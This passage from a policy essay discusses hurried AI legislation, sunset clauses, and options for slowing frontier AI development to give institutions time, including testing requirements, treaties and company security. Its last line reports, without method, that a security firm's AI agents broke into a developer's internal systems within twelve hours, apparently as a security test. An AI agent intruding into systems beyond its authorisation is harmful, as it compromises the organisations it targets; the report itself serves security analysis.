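A law written in a hurry will probably draw on existing text. In September that text was a voluntary scheme that suited the companies it was supposed to restrain. Expiry dates would limit the damage, since legislators would have to revisit a rule that lapses after three years. But expiry dates also let opponents end a good rule by doing nothing when it comes up for renewal. For AI they still seem worthwhile, because any rule written now will need rewriting within a few years anyway.

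#### Gaining time by slowing AI

The remaining option is to give institutions more time. If all the leading developers worked at half their normal speed for two years, institutions would gain one year. Under the forecasts, that would help as much as cutting a year from their lead time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three ways to slow the fastest period of AI progress. A country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to proceed more cautiously, and might persuade its rivals to accept this by promising to share the benefits. Governments could require worthwhile pre-release tests that also slow development. Or developers could start the fastest period earlier, so that the same progress takes longer and peaks at a lower speed. The third option is the oddest because it gives institutions less time to prepare before that period begins. It makes sense only if the speed of change is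 more dangerous than its early arrival, which governments that have barely begun to prepare should doubt.

Gibbons also thinks the American government needs more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. But a country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that rules on testing would probably need international agreement to work. Such an agreement is one of the slowest adaptations, so a government that wanted a treaty to gain time would first need several years to negotiate it.

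A country can slow down alone for about as long as its lead lasts. If American companies are several months ahead of Chinese ones, Washington could require several months of testing without falling behind. In the signed order of June 2026, it asks for at most thirty days. Rivals would narrow the gap further by copying models, so better security at the companies would also give Washington more time. Kornbluh reports that a security firm's AI agents got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under twelve hours.
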